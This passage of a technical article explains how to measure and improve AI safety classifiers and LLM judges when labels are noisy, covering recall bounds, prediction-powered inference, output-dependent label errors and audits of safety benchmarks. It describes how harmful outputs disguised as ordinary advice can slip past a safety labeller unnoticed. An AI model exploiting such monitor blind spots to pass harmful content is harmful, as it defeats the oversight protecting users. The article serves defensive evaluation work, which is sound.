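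Recall is much harder to estimate, because the missed outputs are spread among the unflagged ones. Suppose the experts review 1,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing unsafe, as they would 90% of the time. The true rate p of unsafe outputs among the unflagged ones could still be above zero. The chance of finding nothing in n outputs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

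For 1,000 reviews, the limit is 0.3%, or 2,967 of the 989,110 unflagged outputs. The labeller caught 900 unsafe outputs, so its recall could be as low as 900/(900 + 2,967), or 23%, although it is actually 90%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the experts would have to review about 13,200 unflagged outputs and find no unsafe ones. The labeller meets that standard, but there is only a 26% chance that a sample that size would contain none of its misses.

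Sorting the outputs by score hardly changes this guarantee. Suppose another classifier puts 95 of the 100 missed outputs among the 20,000 with the highest scores, and the experts read all 20,000. If they then read 1,000 of the remaining 969,110 and find no unsafe outputs, the upper limit on unsafe outputs in that remainder is still 2,907. The developer may have good reason to think that low-scoring outputs are safer, but the review was supposed to test that assumption about the classifier.

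In OpenAI's regular audits, auditors checked ten texts per category that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model scored above 0.5. The second group indicated how much the annotators were missing. These samples are useful for finding annotators who need retraining, but they can't reveal harmful texts that both the annotators and the model miss.

### Prediction-powered inference

Gold labels can also be combined with a judge's labels on all the traffic. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this without assuming that the judge is accurate. The method takes the judge's average over all outputs and corrects it by the judge's average error on a random gold sample. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic later added a factor λ that controls how much the judge counts:

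prevalence = λ · (flag rate on all outputs) + average of (gold label − λ · judge's label) on reviewed outputs

Suppose the labeller in the running example is the judge and the experts review 10,000 random outputs. With λ = 1, the flag rate is 1.089% and the average correction is −0.989%, so the estimate is correct on average, at 0.1%. Its standard error is 0.10 percentage points, about three times the 0.032 points from using the gold labels alone, because the judge's false flags add more variation than its correct flags remove.

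The best λ here is 0.083, about the same as the precision of the flags. With this λ, the standard error falls to 0.030 points, slightly lower than with gold labels alone. Adding the judge's million labels helps only about as much as adding 800 gold labels.

The 10,000 gold labels are worth much more, about 61,000, if the developer replaces one judge's flags with the probability from the three independent judges described earlier. But if a tenth of the judges' false flags fall on the same outputs, as in the crime fiction example, the gold labels are worth less than 20,000. The estimate is still right on average in both cases, because this doesn't require the judges to err independently.

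The gold sample still has to contain unsafe outputs. If it contains none, the λ calculated from it is zero, and the method gives a prevalence of exactly zero with no uncertainty. The 3/n limit is more informative in that case.

### Evaluation with imperfect judges

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. A developer who uses a judge to test a new classifier of similar quality can therefore expect only a modest reduction in gold labels.

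*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the judge's average for its error rates, as Rogan and Gladen did for medical tests. Its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in those error rates. Developers often ignore this uncertainty, but it makes a large difference for rare outputs. If a developer has measured the judge's false-flag rate on 1,000 safe outputs, the uncertainty in that rate alone gives the prevalence estimate a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. The interval around an estimate of 0.1% runs from zero to about 0.8%.

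How a developer selects the gold sample also affects the judge's measured accuracy. Ferrao and colleagues used an LLM judge to decide whether a classifier had misdescribed a user's intent. They checked the judge on 100 descriptions, half of which it had rejected. The judge agreed with a domain expert on 74% of them, while two human raters agreed on 80%.

Those figures apply to a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected descriptions. Suppose the expert agreed with 60% of the judge's rejections and 88% of its acceptances, which also averages to 74%. If the judge rejects only 10% of all descriptions, inverse-probability weights would raise the agreement to 85%.

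## When labelling errors depend on the output

The corrections for known error rates assume that a labeller is equally likely to miss any unsafe output. Suppose instead that the 100 missed outputs in the running example all give tips for hiding an eating disorder, worded like ordinary diet advice, which the labeller never recognises as unsafe. The labeller catches the other 900, so its average miss rate is still 10%, and it still flags 1% of safe outputs.

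A developer who knows both average rates would convert a classifier's scores into risks as before, by subtracting 0.01 and dividing by 0.89:

| Kind of output | Number | Share flagged | Corrected risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the labeller recognises | 900 | 100% | 111% | 100% |
| Tips for hiding an eating disorder | 100 | 0% | −1.1% | 100% |
| Safe outputs | 999,000 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

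The corrected risks add up to the right total of 1,000 unsafe outputs. But the correction makes up for the 100 missed outputs by raising the estimated risk for harms that the labeller catches. If the developer limits the risks to between 0 and 100%, the eating-disorder tips get the same risk as a recipe.

### Two worlds with the same labels

More labels from the same labeller would not help. If the policy forbids the tips, the labeller misses every one, but if it allows them, the labeller is right every time. The texts and labels are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these must produce the same classifier, which is wrong in one of them.

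The class-conditional noise model avoids the problem only by assuming that the labeller catches every kind of unsafe output at the same rate. If that rate were 90%, a kind that the labeller never flags could not be unsafe. Knowing the prevalence helps a little more. A developer who knows that there are 1,000 unsafe outputs, and that 900 of the flags are correct, can conclude that 100 of the 989,110 unflagged outputs are unsafe, but can't tell which ones they are.

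Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a general version of this limit. Without clean labels or strong assumptions, no method can guarantee an excess error below a constant times the average noise rate. Choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels already achieves a bound of that order. This agrees with Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues' case for ignoring the noise. It also has the same weakness for rare events, because the average noise rate in the running example is ten times the error rate of a classifier that flags nothing.

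### Noise that preserves the ranking

Learning can still work if the errors follow a helpful pattern. When the miss rate m and false-flag rate f vary with the text, the chance of an "unsafe" label is

(1 − m) · η + f · (1 − η)

where η is again the true chance that the output is unsafe. If this rises whenever η rises, sorting outputs by how often the labeller flags them also sorts them by risk. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the order survives under a broad range of output-dependent noise. A developer who maximises AUROC on the noisy labels then approaches the best true AUROC as the data grow.

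Errors that occur because an output is hard to judge often meet this condition. Suppose a labeller misses 5% of blatantly unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of plainly safe ones. On borderline outputs, half of which are unsafe, it misses 40% of the unsafe ones and flags 5% of the safe ones. It then flags 95% of the blatant outputs, 32.5% of the borderline ones and 1% of the plainly safe ones, so its flag rates rank the three groups correctly by risk.

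Errors caused by missing knowledge need not fit it. The eating-disorder tips may be obviously unsafe to a clinician, yet the labeller flags them less often than recipes. Ranking outputs by how often the labeller flags them puts the tips at the bottom and gives an AUROC of 0.90 on the true labels. On the noisy labels, this ranking gets an AUROC of 0.5414, while a perfect one gets 0.5413. The difference is too small to notice in practice, but it puts the wrong classifier ahead, and a larger test set with the same kind of labels would only make that result look more certain.

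The 2016 paper also covers the case where the developer knows that the risk follows a generalised linear model, meaning that it depends only on a weighted sum of the text's features and rises with that sum. It shows that under the same kind of noise, the noisy labels also follow such a model. An algorithm called the Isotron, which learns the weights and the rising curve together, can therefore recover the ranking.

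A simple structure can be useful even where that theorem does not apply. If the tips share features with the self-harm encouragement that the labeller does flag, a linear classifier may score them high because it cannot make an exception for them. But a safety policy usually covers many unrelated harms, so there is little reason to expect one weighted sum of features to rank them all correctly. The developer would also need evidence from outside the labels that the tips belong with self-harm rather than with diet advice.

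### A limit on the error rate for every text

Another approach assumes that no text has an error rate above some limit. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) builds on "distilled" examples, whose labels match the decisions of the best possible classifier. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes a rule for collecting them. If the limit is ρ, the developer accepts a label for a text when the probability that the labeller gives it exceeds

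(1 + ρ) / 2

A text that is more likely unsafe than safe is safe at most half the time, and when it is unsafe, the labeller calls it safe with probability at most ρ. The labeller therefore calls it safe at most (1 + ρ)/2 of the time. A text labelled "safe" more often than that must be more likely safe than unsafe.

With ρ = 10%, the cut-off is 0.55. A recipe gets a "safe" label 99% of the time, so the rule accepts "safe" for every recipe, including those the labeller flagged. If the estimated probabilities were accurate, this would remove all 9,990 false flags.

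The rule also accepts "safe" for the eating-disorder tips, which always get that label. It requires a limit on the error rate that holds for every text, but the 10% in the running example is an average. The true limit here is 100%, which raises the cut-off to 1. No probability can exceed 1, so a developer who uses the true limit gets no distilled examples. If the developer underestimates the limit, the rule's guarantee is false.

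The 2021 paper then uses the distilled examples to train a second network that predicts how labelling errors depend on the text. For the tips, all the inferred labels in those examples would be "safe" and match the labeller's, so the network would learn that the labeller is always right about them. Discarding doubtful kinds of text doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then has no examples of them to learn from. The theorem in the 2017 paper also requires the distilled examples to cover every kind of text in the full data.

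### Memorised errors on rare kinds

Wrong labels do more harm on rare kinds of output, even when the labeller recognises those outputs most of the time. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Yang Liu, 2021) analyses this effect in large networks that memorise their training labels. When the training data contain few similar examples, there are few correct labels to outweigh a memorised wrong one.

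Suppose a labeller mistakes 10% of unsafe outputs for safe ones, whatever their kind. If a kind occurs seven times in the training data, there is a 0.3% chance that most of its labels are wrong. If it occurs once, there is a 10% chance that its only label is wrong. A network that memorises the wrong label will score the next output of this kind as safe.

Liu also found that common remedies for label noise are more likely to help frequent examples than rare ones. For instance, the corrected targets in Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased loss are right only on average over many examples, so their errors do not cancel out when there is only one example. If that example is unsafe but labelled "safe", its corrected target of −0.011 pushes the score down slightly harder than the original target of zero.

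The 1,000 unsafe outputs in the running example may include dozens of kinds of harm, some of which appear only once or twice. A method can therefore raise average recall while making the rarest harms harder to detect.

### When a student corrects its labeller

A pretrained classifier doesn't learn only from its labels. A large language model has already read about eating disorders, and may recognise the tips for what they are. OpenAI researchers studied how far such knowledge can make up for poor labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They trained strong models, the students, on labels produced by weaker models, and measured

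performance gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the labeller is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

GPT-4 students trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. They recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. Using a loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when the labeller disagrees, raised the recovered share to nearly 80% on the language tasks.

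Like any classifier, a student tends to average out random labelling errors and copy errors that follow a pattern. For example, if 100 labels consistently mark diet tips as safe even when they help someone hide an illness, a strong model can learn that rule, particularly if it trains on those labels for many passes.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their labellers' mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But they warned that human errors may be easier to imitate than a weak model's errors. Pretraining text contains many human judgements, including common mistakes, so a student may already be able to predict how a typical rater would respond to a diet tip.

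The confidence loss helps if the student already scores the tips above its threshold, because the extra term protects that judgement from the wrong labels. If the student scores them below the threshold, the term makes it more confident in its mistake. The threshold also has to suit a rare class. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch counted as positive, which fits balanced tasks. In the running example, that setting would push almost 500,000 safe outputs towards "unsafe".

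### Labels that fail where the model fails

*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured whether labelling errors in self-training coincide with the model's own errors, using BAGEL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Methods such as TTRL train a model to agree with the majority of its own sampled answers. On questions from blind people about their photographs, BAGEL often answered "unanswerable" when the picture did contain the answer. "Unanswerable" was the majority answer in 99.2% of TTRL's training steps, so training mostly reinforced the mistake.

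Kaya and colleagues prove that when an idealised version of this training uses a single question, the model's most common answer at the start stays the most common. Training on many questions can still correct some mistakes, because the model may apply what it learns from one question to another.

In their own method, SIMIT, the model first invents a question similar to the one it has to answer, along with its answer, and then generates a picture to match. The label therefore doesn't depend on the model's ability to solve the original question, although it is wrong if the picture comes out badly.

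To compare methods, the researchers calculated

δ = label error rate where the model errs − label error rate where it is right

Suppose an existing classifier misses 200 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs in the running example, and a labeller misses 100, an overall miss rate of 10%. If the misses are unrelated, the labeller misses 20 of the 200 outputs the classifier missed and 80 of the other 800. Both rates are 10%, so δ is zero, and the labeller correctly labels 180 of the classifier's 200 misses. If all 100 of the labeller's misses are among the classifier's 200, the rates are 50% and 0%, so δ is 50 percentage points, and the labeller correctly labels only 100 of the classifier's misses.

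A developer should calculate δ separately for unsafe outputs. If the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs, independently of the labeller, δ over all one million outputs is 0.2 points in the harmless case and only 1.0 points in the harmful case.

The table shows the results for SIMIT and three of the alternatives, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5.

| Method | Wrong labels, model wrong | Wrong labels, model right | δ, in points |
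|---|---|---|---|
| TTRV (rewards frequent answers) | 85.0% | 5.9% | +79.1 |
| TTRL (rewards the majority answer) | 61.5% | 21.7% | +39.9 |
| SRLM (model judges its own answers) | 54.5% | 32.3% | +22.3 |
| SIMIT | 6.3% | 12.8% | −6.5 |

About a third of the labels were wrong under both TTRV and TTRL, but δ was twice as high under TTRV, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to where the errors fall.

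However, methods with a lower δ did not always correct more mistakes. SIMIT had the lowest δ and corrected the most, 14.4% of the answers that were wrong at the start, but TTRV came second with 9.3% despite the highest δ. The audit also seems to have been small. Its percentages fit a sample of 165 questions, 36 of which the model had answered wrongly, in which case the 6.3% for SIMIT would be one wrong label out of 16. None of the questions concerned safety, so δ is better used to find a problem than to choose between training methods.

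SIMIT's approach suggests a way to get labels for a kind of harm that labellers miss. A developer could specify the harm first, then generate texts that contain it. However, OpenAI's early moderation team had mixed results with synthetic text, and somebody still has to know that this kind of harm exists.

### Random swaps and errors tied to the score

Output-dependent errors in a test set can also make results look stronger than they are. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six benchmarks for judging whether a request is safe in a pictured scene. For example, advice on photographing trains is harmless for someone above a rail yard but dangerous for someone standing on the track.

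The model Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher risk score in 88.0% of 600 pairs, each containing one safe and one unsafe scene. But it labelled only 69.8% of the individual scenes correctly, often calling both scenes in a pair safe. Barrios and Barrios asked whether wrong benchmark labels could explain this gap of 18.2 percentage points.

Random errors could not produce this gap, because swapping the two labels in a random share ε of the pairs shrinks the expected gap to (1 − 2ε) times its true size. With 5% of pairs swapped, a measured gap of 18.2 points would mean a true gap of about 20.2.

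Labelling errors that depend on the model's scores can enlarge the measured gap between ranking rate and accuracy. Suppose the model ranks only 80% of pairs correctly, and the benchmark's labels are swapped in 8% of pairs. In all of these swapped pairs, the model ranks the scenes wrongly and calls both safe. Each swap makes a wrong ranking look correct, so the measured ranking rate is 88%. Accuracy stays the same, because the model still gets one scene right and one wrong in each swapped pair, so the measured gap is eight points too large.

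The researchers also tested how few errors would matter in the worst case. One part of the gap comes from rankings that are correct within a pair but don't carry over to other scenes. Swapping the labels of just 9 to 11 well-chosen pairs, under 2% of the total, made this part statistically indistinguishable from zero. Eleven random swaps would reduce the whole gap only from 18.2 to about 17.5 points.

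Some labelling errors may be concentrated in one category. An annotator who did not know the labels saw danger in only 4 of 20 "offensive" situations labelled unsafe in the benchmark. Excluding that category barely changed the part of the gap that no single threshold could close. However, 20 items are too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody checked the other categories this way.

### Finding a kind that the labeller never flags

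The most direct check is to collect gold labels for each type of harm. Suppose the million outputs include 5,000 safe ones about dieting as well as the 100 tips, and a topic search finds all 5,100. If experts read 400 of these at random, they would find about eight tips, none of which the labeller had flagged. If the labeller missed 10% of such tips, the chance of it missing all eight would be one in 100 million. Even if the experts found only three tips, the chance of it missing all three would be one in 1,000.

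Once the developer knows where to look, it is therefore much easier to detect that a labeller misses a kind of harm entirely than to estimate a miss rate precisely. A random sample of 400 from all traffic would have only a 4% chance of containing any of the tips. The developer can start with each clause of the policy, then move to topics where a harmful text could pass for ordinary advice. The experts also have to recognise the harm, since an expert with the same blind spot would give a gold label that confirms the error.

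Comparing the original labeller with one that works differently can suggest topics to search. A second LLM judge with the same instructions may share the first one's errors, so a clinician, or a model that reads the whole conversation instead of a single output, is a better choice. Suppose the new labeller catches 60 of the 100 tips and flags 1% of safe outputs. It would flag 110 of the 5,100 outputs about dieting, while the original labeller flags 50. On most other topics the two would flag similar numbers. Experts who read the 110 flagged outputs would find 60 tips, far more than they would find in 400 outputs chosen at random.

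The original labeller may be right despite the disagreement, because a second labeller that is too suspicious of diet advice would produce the same flags. The experts still have to read the texts and decide what the policy means.

Developers can also check whether features that should be irrelevant to safety predict the labels. In one benchmark, Barrios and Barrios found that image size alone predicted 82.3% of the labels, because the safe and unsafe pictures came from different sources. For text, developers can train a simple classifier on length, formatting and source. If it predicts the labels well, a larger classifier may be learning the same shortcut, even if every label is correct.

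If these checks leave doubt, a developer can report results under a range of assumptions about the errors. The table assumes that the labeller misses 100 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs and the classifier learns everything else perfectly.

| Where the 100 misses fall | Overall recall | Recall on the unrecognised kind |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all kinds | 100% | No such kind |
| Half in one unrecognised kind | 95% | 0% |
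| All in one unrecognised kind | 90% | 0% |

If the average miss rate could be anywhere from 5 to 20%, overall recall could be as low as 80%. The last column matters more to the people affected, because a classifier with 95% overall recall can still miss every example of one harm.

The same reasoning applies when a developer compares two classifiers. Suppose the first catches 850 of 1,000 unsafe test outputs and the second catches 830. If the test labels are wrong at random, both lose about the same proportion of their correct flags, and their order is unlikely to change. But if 21 of the outputs that only the first caught turn out to be safe, the first falls behind. Before relying on such a small lead, a developer can have experts recheck the outputs on which the two classifiers disagree.
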